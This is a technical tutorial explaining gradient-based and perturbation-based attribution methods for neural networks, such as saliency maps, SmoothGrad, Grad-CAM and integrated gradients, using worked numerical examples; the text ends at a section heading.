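# Gradient-based and perturbation-based attribution: explaining which inputs drove a neural network's output

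## What does it mean to ask which inputs drove an output?

An attribution explains a single output of a machine-learning model by giving each feature of the input a score. A feature is a part of the input, such as a pixel or patch of an image, a word, or a column in a table of patient data. Each score represents that feature's contribution to the output. Researchers often display the scores as colors over the image or text, and call the result a heatmap or saliency map.

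Deng, Pei and colleagues (2025) define attribution formally in *Attribution Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*. For a trained network f and an input x = (x₁, …, xₙ), an attribution is a vector (a₁, …, aₙ) in which aᵢ reflects the influence of xᵢ on the number f(x). Most of the difficulty is in defining "influence". Their survey shows the heatmaps that nine popular methods produce for one photograph of a bird, and the heatmaps differ a great deal.

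People also want the scores for different purposes. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) mentions checking whether a model relies on something it should not, such as a watermark that happens to appear on one class of images. Scientists hope to find new associations in their data, and others want to know what to change to get a different result.

### The network, its target score and its gradient

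For the purposes of attribution, a neural network is a function from a list of numbers to one or more numbers. It works in layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products (usually with a constant, the bias) and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. A common one is the ReLU, or rectified linear unit, which leaves a positive sum as it is and replaces a negative sum with zero. Training sets the weights, and attribution takes them as fixed. A network small enough to follow by hand has two features and two hidden units:

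h₁ = ReLU(3x₁ − 2x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

f = h₁ + 5h₂

At the input (2, 1) the first unit gives 4, the second gives 0, and f is 4.

A classifier has one output per class, and a language model has one for every entry in its vocabulary. These raw outputs are called logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum of the results. An attribution explains one number, the target score, which the analyst has to choose. This choice can change the result. Suppose a patch of an image leaves the logit for "cat" unchanged and lowers the logit for "dog". The patch has no effect if the target score is the cat logit, but it has a positive effect if the target score is the cat probability.

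The gradient lists the rate at which the target score changes with a very small change in each feature. In the two-unit network at (2, 1), raising x₁ by 0.01 raises f by 0.03, and raising x₂ by 0.01 lowers it by 0.02, so the gradient is (3, −2). Backpropagation finds these rates by working backward from the output, where f changes at rate 1 with h₁ and at rate 5 with h₂. A ReLU passes the rate back unchanged if its sum is positive and passes back zero if its sum is negative. The rate for x₁ is therefore 1 × 1 × 3 + 5 × 0 × (−1) = 3, and the rate for x₂ is 1 × 1 × (−2) + 5 × 0 × 1 = −2. In a deep network, the rate for a feature is likewise the sum of these products over every path from the feature to the output.

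One backward pass computes the output's rate of change with respect to every feature, whereas forward differentiation takes one pass per feature (*Automatic differentiation in machine learning*, 2015). The backward pass needs extra memory to store the intermediate values it reuses from the forward run. According to *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026), a full gradient often takes about four to five times as much computation as evaluating the function once.

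Attribution for text needs a further step to get one score per token. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each as an embedding, a long list of numbers learned in training. The gradient has one entry for each number in the embedding, and these entries must be combined into a single score. *ABLE* (2026), a method for comparing language models by their attributions, uses the dot product of embedding and gradient, which multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results. *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (2025) takes a norm, a measure of size that ignores sign. For an embedding of (2, 1) and a gradient of (3, −2), the dot product is 4, while the sum of the gradient's absolute values, which is one kind of norm, is 5.

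For a whole answer, *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) uses the log-probability as the target score. This is the sum, over the answer's tokens, of the logarithm of the probability the model gives each token, given the prompt and the tokens before it. An answer of two tokens with probabilities 0.5 and 0.8 has a target score of log 0.4, or about −0.92. Features can also be coarser than tokens. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) scores "sources", which are any parts of the input sequence that the analyst marks out.

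### Sensitivity, contribution and removal

Someone who asks which inputs drove an output may mean any of three things. The first is sensitivity, or how much the target score would change if a feature changed slightly. The second is contribution, or how much of the difference between the input's score and a baseline's score is due to the feature. The baseline is a reference input that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image. The third is what happens to the score when the feature is removed.

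For example, the linear model f = 3x₁ − 2x₂ gives a score of 4 at the input (2, 1). Its sensitivities are its weights, (3, −2), which are the same at every input. With (0, 0) as the baseline, the contributions are the weights times the input's difference from the baseline, (6, −2). They add up to 4, the score at the input minus the score at the baseline, a property called completeness. Removing x₁ by setting it to zero lowers the score from 4 to −2, an effect of 6, while removing x₂ in the same way raises the score to 6, an effect of −2.

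Contribution and removal agree here, but the gradient differs from both. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) illustrate the difference in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* with two investments that grow into a final capital of 1.05x₁ + 10x₂. An extra dollar adds more to the final capital if it goes into the second investment. But if the investor had put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first would account for $105,000 of the final $115,000 and the second for only $10,000. The two rankings are opposite, and both are correct. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) draws the same distinction for text, between "sensitivity" and "saliency", since a model can be sensitive to changes at some position in a sentence even though the word there mattered little to the prediction.

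In a nonlinear model, an input's contribution can also differ from the effect of removing it. Near (2, 1), the two-unit network computes exactly 3x₁ − 2x₂, because h₁ is on and h₂ is off. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) treats piecewise-linear models in general this way, as collections of linear models, each valid in its own neighborhood. Setting x₁ to zero moves the input out of the neighborhood of (2, 1) to (0, 1), where h₁ is off, h₂ is on, and the score is 5. Removing x₁ therefore raises the score from 4 to 5, even though the 3x₁ term contributes 6 at (2, 1).

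| At the input (2, 1), baseline (0, 0) | Linear model | Two-unit network |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (3, −2) | (3, −2) |
| Contributions, moving in a straight line from the baseline | (6, −2) | (6, −2) |
| Effects of removing one feature | (6, −2) | (−1, −2) |

For x₁ in the network, the three answers are 3, 6 and −1. All three are correct, but they measure different things. The gradient describes how the network behaves very close to the input, the contributions depend on how it behaves between the baseline and the input, and the removal effect compares its output at two separate points.

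The effect of x₁ also depends on the value of x₂. Raising x₁ from 0 to 2 adds 6 to the score when x₂ is 0 but subtracts 1 when x₂ is 1. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (Oh, 2026) calls these the standalone and in-context effects of a feature and labels the ways they can relate. Here, the label for x₁ would be "reversed". The relationship also varies between features in real tabular data. Among pairs of features with nearly identical scores from SHAP, a widely used method, 45 to 57 percent contained two features with different labels.

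A single list of scores would work for groups of every size if the scores of any group of features added up to the change in the target score when the whole group is removed. Ancona and colleagues prove that five common methods meet this requirement only if the model is linear, or behaves linearly on the task, in which case all five give the same scores. In the two-unit network, removing the features one at a time has effects of −1 and −2, but removing both has an effect of 4, so no two scores can match all three effects. Nearly linear behavior does occur in practice. In the same experiments, a very shallow network for classifying film reviews treated each word almost independently of its context, and the methods gave equivalent results.

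### Two families of methods

Attribution methods differ in how much access to the model they require. Gradient-based and other backward methods work back from the target score to the input features, so they require the network's weights and intermediate values. Perturbation-based methods change or remove parts of the input, run the model again and compare the outputs. They only require the ability to run the model, so they work even on a commercial system that outsiders can only query, or on a model that has no gradient. Methods that fit a surrogate, a simple model that imitates the network on altered copies of one input, also require only this access.

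Perturbation methods need much more computation than gradient methods. In *Building Bridges, Not Walls*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) give the rule of thumb that perturbation takes a number of model runs proportional to the number of features, while gradients take one or a few forward and backward passes. A 224-by-224 image has 50,176 pixels, so removing them one at a time takes 50,176 runs. Testing every combination of features is infeasible for images, since even 20 features have more than a million subsets. Ancona and colleagues cite a perturbation method that could take hours for a single image.

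Analysts can run the network fewer times by removing patches of an image instead of single pixels, but the result then depends on the patch size. When Ancona and colleagues covered parts of a photograph with gray squares, the heatmap was concentrated on the main subject only for the larger squares.

Apart from speed, perturbation has the advantage that its score is the difference between two outputs the model actually produced, whereas a backward score is often hard to relate to any particular change in the output. Its disadvantage is that a photograph with a gray square in it may be out-of-distribution, meaning unlike anything in the training data, and the model's output on it may be a poor guide to how the model handles ordinary photographs.

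### The choices behind a score

A heatmap does not display the assumptions that went into it. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey from July 2026, sort these assumptions into five kinds:

- the value function, which fixes what it means for a feature to be absent;
- the reference, or baseline, for the comparison;
- the path from the reference to the actual input;
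- the perturbation distribution, meaning which altered inputs count as neighbors of the original;
- the conservation rule, by which some backward methods divide up credit at each layer.

Every method needs at least one of them. The survey's example is the function x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1), where the score is 1. Along a straight line from the baseline (0, 0) to the input, each feature receives half of the score. From the baseline (1, 0), only x₂ has to change, so x₂ receives the full score and x₁ receives none. If the two features are always equal in the data, (1, 0) never occurs, and it may not make sense to evaluate the model there.

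The path can matter just as much. In the two-unit network, if we move from (0, 0) to (2, 1) by changing x₁ first and then x₂, the contributions of x₁ and x₂ are (6, −2). If we change x₂ first, they are (−1, 5). Both pairs add up to 4. Averaging over the two orders gives (2.5, 1.5), which is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing credit.

The right baseline for text is not obvious. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses a model trained to fill in masked tokens, so the mask embedding has a learned meaning, which is that there is no information at this position. Language models that generate text from left to right have no equivalent. A zero embedding or a padding token is an out-of-distribution input for them, so a score relative to it is hard to interpret.

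Sarpong and Commey conclude that dependence on the baseline is correct behavior as long as the analyst states the baseline, and they offer a ten-item checklist of what to report, from the target score to the number of samples. Deng and colleagues instead assume that one truly faithful attribution exists, which would mean that some of the methods behind those differing bird maps are unfaithful. The small examples support Sarpong and Commey, since (6, −2) and (−1, 5) are both exact for their paths. But reporting all the choices does not establish which of them suits a given purpose. Haufe and colleagues argue that many popular methods were introduced as algorithms without a prior definition of the right answer, so the method ends up defining the problem it solves.

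### Training data, and the world outside the model

Attribution to inputs takes the trained model as given. If a spam filter reacts to the word "free", an attribution may reveal that, but it does not show which training emails led the filter to react that way. Training-data attribution addresses that question. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) describes it as estimating how an output would change if a training example were absent or had a different weight. The exact answer requires training the model again, so most methods approximate it. The best-known approximations, influence functions, use gradients with respect to the model's weights. *Under the Influence* (2026) checked them on language models and found that the examples they pick out are relevant on average but do not always have the property under study.

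It is easier to mistake an attribution for a claim about the world rather than the model. *cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) gives an example in which a patient eats breakfast before a blood test, against the doctor's instructions. The glucose reading is 85, plus 0.4 for each unit of carbohydrate eaten, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus noise. When a model predicts diabetes from glucose and carbohydrate intake, high intake gets a negative Shapley value, meaning that it counts against diabetes. This is a sound description of the prediction, because a reading of 125 points to diabetes in a patient who ate nothing, whereas 100 units of carbohydrate would explain the extra 40 without diabetes. But it would be wrong to conclude that eating carbohydrates protects against diabetes, since the two are independent in this example.

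*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) gives an even simpler example. Let x₁ be a signal plus a disturbance, and let x₂ be the disturbance alone. The model x₁ − x₂ recovers the signal perfectly, and its weights on x₁ and x₂ are equal in magnitude, even though x₂ contains none of the signal.

Applied studies of real patients have the same problem. *Development and validation of interpretable machine learning models*, a study that predicts live births after fertility treatment, warns that a high SHAP score for embryo quality or the woman's age is not evidence that changing that variable would change the chance of a birth, because the data are observational and several of the predictors are correlated.

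## What does the gradient show, and when does it mislead?

The simplest attribution method is to compute the gradient of the target score and display it. Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues proposed this in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (2009). By their account, decision trees were then the only classifiers that came with explanations of single predictions. For a two-class problem, their "explanation vector" is the gradient of the probability of the positive class. The sign of each entry shows whether the probability rises or falls when that feature increases slightly, and the size shows how fast.

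In one test, Baehrens and colleagues used a classifier that separated *Iris versicolor* from two other iris species by petal and sepal measurements. The explanations for the other two species pointed in opposite directions, because *Iris setosa* has smaller petals than *versicolor* and *Iris virginica* has larger ones. A single ranking of features for the whole data set would not have shown this. The classifier labeled each flower by its nearest neighbors in the data, so its output jumped from one label to another and had no useful gradient. The researchers therefore fitted a smooth approximation to the classifier and used the approximation's gradient.

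Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, brought the idea to deep image classifiers. Close to a given image I₀, they approximated the logit S of a class by a linear function,

S(I) ≈ w · I + b,

where w is the gradient of S at I₀. A color pixel has three numbers and so three gradient entries, and they gave the pixel the largest of the three in absolute value. On their reading, the brightest pixels in the map are the ones that need to change least to affect the score most.

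Simonyan and colleagues expected the pixels with the largest gradients to lie on the object, and tested this in a 2013 contest for locating objects in photographs. Boxes drawn with the help of the gradient maps had an error rate of 46.4 percent. The winning system's error rate was 29.9 percent, but it was trained on images with the locations marked, whereas their network was trained only on class labels. Large gradients therefore tend to gather around the object, but the test did not measure how much each pixel contributed to the score.

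Taking absolute values also removes the distinction between evidence for a class and evidence against it. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) nonetheless found in *SmoothGrad* that it gave clearer pictures for ordinary photographs. They suggest this may be because the sign depends on the surroundings. The gradient for "ball" is negative for a dark ball on a bright background and positive for a white ball on a dark one. The sign is informative for handwritten digits, which are always white on black in the standard data set.

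### Gradient times input

Multiplying each entry of the gradient by the feature's value gives a different attribution, aᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ. *Not Just a Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) describes it as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were set to zero. It therefore estimates the effect of a feature's whole value, measured from zero, rather than the effect of a small change to the feature, as the plain gradient does.

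The estimate is exact for a linear model without a bias. For the two-unit network of the previous section, f = ReLU(3x₁ − 2x₂) + 5 ReLU(x₂ − x₁), the products at (2, 1) are (6, −2). They add up to the score, as they do in any ReLU network without biases. But the 6 is a badly wrong estimate of the effect of removing x₁, since setting x₁ to zero raises the score by 1 rather than lowering it by 6.

Multiplying the gradient by the input also makes zero a baseline, even if the analyst didn't intend it. Smilkov and colleagues point out that if black pixels have the value 0, the map can never highlight a black ball on a white background. They add that the products look sharper than plain gradients partly because the photograph itself is sharp. An edge in the photograph produces an edge in the map even where the gradient has none.

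### Saturation

A feature can have a large effect on the score and still have a gradient of zero. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show this with a network of one input and one ReLU:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

The output is 0 at x = 0, rises with slope 1 until it reaches 1 at x = 1, and then stays at 1. The gradient at x = 2 is therefore 0. Only the input could have raised the output from 0 to 1, yet the gradient attributes nothing to it, and neither does gradient times input, since 2 × 0 = 0.

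| x | f(x) | Gradient | Gradient times input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Sundararajan and colleagues made this into a requirement: if an input and its baseline differ in one feature and get different outputs, that feature must receive a nonzero score. They named the requirement "sensitivity", which is confusing because the gradient fails it by measuring sensitivity only to small changes. At x = 2 a small change has no effect, so the zero gradient is accurate, and there are proofs that gradients are correct for very local questions of this kind. But it is a mistake to interpret the zero as meaning that the feature did not matter.

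Saturation is common in classifiers because evidence is often redundant. Once an input contains enough evidence for a class, a small change in any one feature may not affect the output. A ReLU that switches off can hide a feature in the same way. Shrikumar and colleagues give an example of a network whose output falls from 0.5 at the baseline to 0.1 at the input because its only ReLU has switched off, and both gradients are zero at that input. They also trained a network to classify DNA sequences as positive only if they contained both the GATA and CAGATG patterns. In the example they show, gradient times input missed GATA.

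### Noise and SmoothGrad

Gradient maps of photographs usually look speckled, with bright pixels scattered over the background. The network may depend on those pixels, but the speckle may also arise because the gradient of a ReLU network can change abruptly between almost identical inputs.

In the two-unit network, the second unit switches on where x₂ exceeds x₁. Moving the input from (1, 0.99) to (1, 1.01) crosses that boundary and changes the score only from 1.02 to 1.03, but the gradient jumps from (3, −2) to (−2, 3), reversing both signs. A deep network has a vast number of such boundaries.

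Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017), in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, worked out how fast this gets worse with depth. They proved that in an untrained ReLU network with random weights and L layers, the correlation between the gradients at two typical inputs is 1/2ᴸ, which is about 0.001 for ten layers. The gradient is a sum over the paths whose units are all on. In each layer, typically only half the units that are on for the first input are also on for the second, so the share of paths in common halves with every layer. In a 24-layer network, the gradients along a row of closely spaced inputs looked like white noise.

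The correlation falls much more slowly in residual networks, in which each layer adds its result to its own input. With the usual normalization, it falls in proportion to 1/√L, where L is the number of layers. For 100 layers, the theory predicts a correlation of 0.7 or 0.1, depending on how strongly the network scales down the layers' contributions.

Balduzzi and colleagues' theorem does not by itself explain speckled heatmaps, because they were studying why deep networks are hard to train and expected training to reduce the effect. Smilkov and colleagues found more direct evidence in a trained classifier. As they moved from one image to another that looked identical to a person, the derivatives for a single pixel fluctuated strongly, even though the network classified every image on the path correctly.

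Their remedy, SmoothGrad, is to add random noise to the image several times and average the gradient maps:

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) Σₖ ∇f(x + εₖ), with each εₖ drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.

In the two-unit network at (1, 1), which is on the boundary, small noise puts about half of the copies on each side. SmoothGrad averages the gradients from the two sides, (3, −2) and (−2, 3), and gets about (0.5, 0.5). No single point nearby has that gradient. It is the gradient of a blurred version of the network, whose score at each point is the original network's average score over noisy copies of that point. SmoothGrad therefore describes a slightly different function from the one that made the prediction.

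For photographs, Smilkov and colleagues recommended a σ of 10 to 20 percent of the range of pixel values, and saw little change beyond 50 samples. With 50 samples, the method takes about 50 times as much computation as a plain gradient. The researchers judged the results by eye, on 200 images, because they had no correct maps to compare with. The smoothed maps were more coherent than plain gradients, but people hope to see coherent maps, so smoothing would look like an improvement even if the network did rely on scattered pixels.

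Smoothing helps with saturation only if the noise reaches the sloping part of the function. In the one-ReLU example at x = 2, noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 almost never brings x below 1, so the averaged gradient stays practically zero. With a standard deviation of 1, it is about 0.16.

Adding more noise also has a drawback, because many of the noisy copies contain values outside the valid range (*AdaptGrad*, 2024). A fully white pixel, for example, exceeds the maximum brightness in half of the copies. According to *AdaptGrad*, these samples add noise to almost every SmoothGrad map, in a proportion as high as 12.6 percent.

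### DeconvNet and guided backpropagation

Other researchers got cleaner pictures by changing the backward pass. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) used DeconvNet to look for the pattern in an image that excites a given hidden unit. DeconvNet keeps that unit's activation, sets the others in its layer to zero, and runs the network's operations in reverse. Max-pooling keeps only the largest value in each small area, so DeconvNet puts the signal back where that value was. It then sets negative signals to zero and applies the layer's filters in transposed form, repeating these steps down to the pixels.

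Simonyan and colleagues showed that DeconvNet is the same as ordinary backpropagation except at the ReLU. Backpropagation blocks the signal where the ReLU was off in the forward pass, while DeconvNet blocks it where the signal itself is negative, regardless of the forward pass. In *Striving for Simplicity*, Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) combined the two conditions in guided backpropagation, which lets a signal through only if the ReLU was on and the signal is positive.

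| Sum entering the ReLU | Signal from above | Gradient passes | DeconvNet passes | Guided backpropagation passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | −3 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| −2 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| −2 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the two-unit network at (2, 1), the backward signals reaching the hidden units are 1 and 5, and only the first unit is on. Guided backpropagation gives (3, −2), the same as the gradient. DeconvNet also passes the 5 back through the second unit and gives (−2, 3), so x₂ gets a positive score because of its effect on a unit that is off.

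Springenberg and colleagues acknowledge that neither method computes a true gradient. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) note in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* that both methods also cannot identify features that lower the output, because they drop negative signals. Sundararajan and colleagues give counterexamples showing that neither method solves saturation.

Guided backpropagation produces sharp pictures in which a reader can make out eyes, ears and fur, but they should be treated with suspicion. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) show that for a photograph of a cat and a dog, the map for "cat" is almost the same as the map for "dog". Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) argue in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* that DeconvNet and guided backpropagation partly reconstruct the input image, and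 that the reconstruction is unrelated to the network's decision. Guided backpropagation also fails tests that replace the network's weights with random ones.

The pictures were still useful in Zeiler and Fergus's original work, where they showed that the early layers of a leading image classifier were missing mid-sized patterns and contained artifacts. Zeiler and Fergus fixed both problems by using smaller filters at more closely spaced positions, which also made the classifier more accurate.

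### Grad-CAM

Selvaraju and colleagues avoided pixel-level noise by stopping the backward pass before it reached the pixels. A convolutional network slides small filters across the image, and each filter in a layer produces a channel, which is a grid of numbers recording how strongly the filter responded at each position. In the last convolutional layer, the channels tend to respond to whole objects or their parts, and the grid still preserves roughly where they are. Grad-CAM builds its map from these channels:

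1. Run the network, and compute the gradient of the class logit with respect to every number in the last convolutional layer.
2. Average the gradients over all positions in a channel k. The result is the channel's weight, αₖ.
3. Multiply each channel's grid Aₖ by its weight and add the grids together.
4. Apply a ReLU, which sets negative totals to zero: map = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAₖ).
5. Enlarge the map to the size of the image by interpolation.

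Suppose there are two channels, each a 2-by-2 grid. The first has a response of 4 at the top left and 0 elsewhere, and its four gradients are 1, 1, 0 and 0, so its weight is 0.5. The second has a response of 2 at the bottom right and 0 elsewhere, and its gradients are all −1, so its weight is −1. The weighted sum is 2 at the top left and −2 at the bottom right, and the ReLU sets the −2 to 0, so only the top left remains.

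Grad-CAM maps are coarse because they have only one value for each position in the last convolutional layer. In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, that layer had 14 by 14 positions, so for an image 224 pixels wide each position corresponds to a block of 16 by 16 pixels. Enlarging the map makes it look smooth but adds no detail. An earlier layer gives a finer grid, but they found that its maps were much worse at distinguishing classes. To get fine detail, they also multiplied the enlarged map by the output of guided backpropagation ("Guided Grad-CAM"), but that detail comes from a method that hardly distinguishes the classes.

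In an image of a cat and a dog, Grad-CAM highlighted the cat for the class "cat" and the dog for "dog", which guided backpropagation did not do. Boxes drawn from Grad-CAM's maps had the wrong location or class in 56.5 percent of images, compared with 61.1 percent for Simonyan and colleagues' gradients on the same network. Grad-CAM's maps also resembled maps made by covering up parts of the image, but took a small fraction of the computation.

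The averaging in step 2 can drop a channel from the map even though the score depends on it. For example, if a channel's gradient is 1 over the left half of the grid and −1 over the right half, its weight is 0. This cannot happen in a network that only averages each channel before its final linear layer, because the gradient is then the same at every position. The ReLU in step 4 removes evidence against the class by design. *Visual Explanations from Deep Networks via Riemann-Stieltjes Integrated Gradient-based Localization* (2022) points out that Grad-CAM also fails the sensitivity requirement because it relies on gradients at a single input.

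### Which score to differentiate

Simonyan et al., Smilkov et al. and Selvaraju et al. all took the gradient of a class logit. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) raised a basic objection in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*. Adding the same function g(x) to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, because the factor e^g(x) cancels from the numerator and denominator. But it changes each logit's gradient by the gradient of g, which can be anything.

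For example, let the logit for "cat" be 3x₁ and the logit for "dog" be x₁ + x₂. The gradient of the cat logit is (3, 0), so x₂ appears not to matter. Adding 10x₂ to both logits leaves the probabilities unchanged for every input, but the gradient of the cat logit becomes (3, 10), and x₂ appears to matter most. The usual training loss depends only on the probabilities, so it is the same for both versions of the network.

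The gradient of a single logit is therefore weak evidence about why a classifier preferred one class to another. This problem does not affect target scores that depend only on the probabilities, such as the difference between two logits. In the example, the cat logit minus the dog logit is 2x₁ − x₂ in both networks, with gradient (2, −1). Shrikumar and colleagues had already recommended a similar correction in 2016, subtracting the average over all classes from the weights of the final layer. The problem also does not affect a network with a single output, such as one that predicts a price, because it has no other logits to shift.

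The gradient of the probability itself is close to zero when a prediction is confident. With two classes, it equals p(1 − p) times the gradient of the logit difference, and when p is 0.999, that factor is about 0.001. The logit difference avoids both problems, but the analyst has to choose which class to compare with. Srinivas and Fleuret also warn that even the gradient of the loss can differ greatly between two networks whose losses are nearly the same.

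Their argument proves that logit gradients could be arbitrary, but in ordinary trained networks they tend to pick out the object. A logit can be read as the logarithm of an unnormalized probability density over images of that class, so its gradient points toward images that are more typical of the class. Srinivas and Fleuret hypothesized that the gradient looks sensible when this implicit density resembles the real one. They tested this by training some networks to bring the two densities closer together and others to push them apart. The gradients became more structured and more explanatory in the first case and less so in the second. Bringing the densities closer also reduced accuracy on a standard set of small images in 100 categories from 78.0 to 72.2 percent.

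If they are right, a gradient map that outlines a dog may reflect what the network has learned about how dogs look in general, more than what made it classify this photograph as "dog" rather than "cat".

### Plain gradients in recent work

Some recent research on language models still uses the plain gradient or its product with the input. Two examples from the previous section are *ABLE* and the 2025 study that relates language models' explanations to the brain. Both use the scores as data for a further comparison, where noise in one map may matter less than it would to someone reading that map alone.

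In image classification, plain gradients are now used largely within other methods. Wang and colleagues describe one that passes credit backward through the network and takes its starting values from the gradients at the last convolutional layer. Surveys still cover older variants such as DeconvNet and guided backpropagation. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) lists the relatively high resolution of their heatmaps as their main strength and notes that both fail the sensitivity requirement.

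## What does integrating gradients from a baseline add?

A gradient at a single input misses any effect that has already leveled off there. Sundararajan and colleagues proposed integrated gradients to solve this problem. The method averages the gradients at many points between a baseline and the input. For a baseline x′ and an input x, feature i receives the score

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα.

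As α goes from 0 to 1, the point x′ + α(x − x′) moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input. In practice, the computation has four steps:

1. Choose a baseline, such as a black image.
2. Place evenly spaced points along the line. With a black baseline, these are copies of the photograph that get gradually brighter.
3. Compute the gradient of the target score at each point, and average the gradients.
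4. Multiply each entry of the average by the feature's displacement, xᵢ − x′ᵢ.

For the saturation function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), the gradient at x = 2 is 0. But on the line from the baseline 0 to the input 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second. Multiplying the average gradient, 0.5, by the displacement, 2, gives x an attribution of 1, which equals the increase in the output.

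Integrating gradients from a baseline doesn't always change the attributions. In a ReLU network without biases, scaling the input up from zero scales every hidden value by the same factor, so the same units stay on along the line. The gradient is then constant, and integrated gradients from a zero baseline equals gradient times input. For example, both methods give (6, −2) at the input (2, 1) for the two-unit network of the earlier sections, f = ReLU(3x₁ − 2x₂) + 5 ReLU(x₂ − x₁).

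### Completeness

The scores add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline. To prove this, let g(α) = f(x′ + α(x − x′)) be the output along the line, so that g(0) = f(x′) and g(1) = f(x). By the chain rule,

g′(α) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)).

By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the integral of g′ from 0 to 1 is g(1) − g(0). Integrating the right-hand side term by term gives the sum of the scores, and therefore

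Σᵢ IGᵢ(x) = f(x) − f(x′).

*Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* (Lerma and Lucas, 2021) identifies and repairs a gap in the 2017 version of this proof. The 2017 proof assumed only that f is continuous and has a gradient almost everywhere. The Cantor staircase function meets both conditions, yet it climbs from 0 to 1 with a slope of zero almost everywhere. The repaired proof requires a limit on how fast f can change, which common networks satisfy, and a gradient at almost every point of the line.

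The second condition can fail. The function max(x₁, x₂) has no gradient on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1). Scores exist for inputs close to that line, but they are unstable. Moving the input from (1.01, 1) to (1, 1.01) shifts all the credit from x₁ to x₂. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions to Internal Neuron Attributions* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) proves that integrated gradients can be hypersensitive in this way for networks with ReLU or max units, so averaging gradients along a line does not guarantee a stable heatmap.

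Completeness makes the total score for a group of features meaningful. Sundararajan and colleagues added up scores this way for a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a given target. For one molecule, bonded pairs of atoms contributed 46 percent of the score, and all other pairs together contributed −3 percent. The scores also exposed a flaw in a related network. Several atoms had identical scores despite having different neighbors, because the network did not fully combine the information about atoms with the information about pairs.

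### How many steps are enough

A computer can only take gradients at a finite number of points, so the scores are approximate. Completeness provides a check, because any difference between the sum of the scores and f(x) − f(x′) must come from the approximation. For the saturation function, with the gradient taken at the end of each step, this completeness gap shrinks as follows:

| Steps | Score of x | Completeness gap |
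|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 25 | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| 125 | 0.992 | 0.008 |

Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum of the attributions within 5 percent of the difference between the outputs at the input and the baseline. They recommend adding steps if the gap is larger, and they used 100 to 1,000 for a highly nonlinear translation system. Each step requires one gradient computation, so 100 steps take about 100 times as much computation as a plain gradient. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, used 500 steps for photographs and suggest comparing the gap with the size of the output.

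A small gap does not prove that each score is accurate, since errors in different features can cancel. It also doesn't support the choice of baseline, because completeness holds for every baseline.

### Axioms from the theory of cost sharing

Sundararajan and colleagues arrived at their method by writing down axioms, or properties that any attribution method should have. They had found no experiment that could separate a faulty attribution method from a faulty model or from a model's odd behavior on altered inputs. Besides completeness, they required sensitivity, which plain gradients fail because of saturation, and four other properties:

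- **Implementation invariance:** two networks that give the same output for every possible input get the same scores, even if their weights and layers differ.
- **Linearity:** if a model is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of their scores.
- **Dummy:** a feature that never affects the output gets zero.
- **Symmetry:** if swapping two features never changes the output, and they have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, they get equal scores.

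Integrated gradients has these four properties because gradients depend only on the function a network computes, the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, a dummy feature has a gradient of zero everywhere, and two symmetric features have equal values, and so equal gradients, all along the line.

The formula comes from economics, where it is known as Aumann-Shapley cost sharing. The features correspond to the demands of the participants in a joint project, the output to the total cost, and the baseline to zero demand. Each participant pays, per unit, the marginal cost of its demand, averaged as all demands grow in proportion from zero to their final levels. Suppose two towns need 1 and 3 units of water from a shared reservoir whose cost is the square of the total demand, so the total cost is 16. As total demand grows from 0 to 4, the marginal cost rises from 0 to 8 and averages 4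 per unit, so the towns pay 4 and 12.

The Shapley value, which averages over the orders in which features can change, also satisfies all these axioms but can divide the credit differently. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x₁, x₂) at the input (1, 3), with a baseline of (0, 0). Integrated gradients gives x₁ all the credit because it is the smaller value all along the line, while the Shapley value gives each feature half. The researchers call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective".

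### The uniqueness dispute

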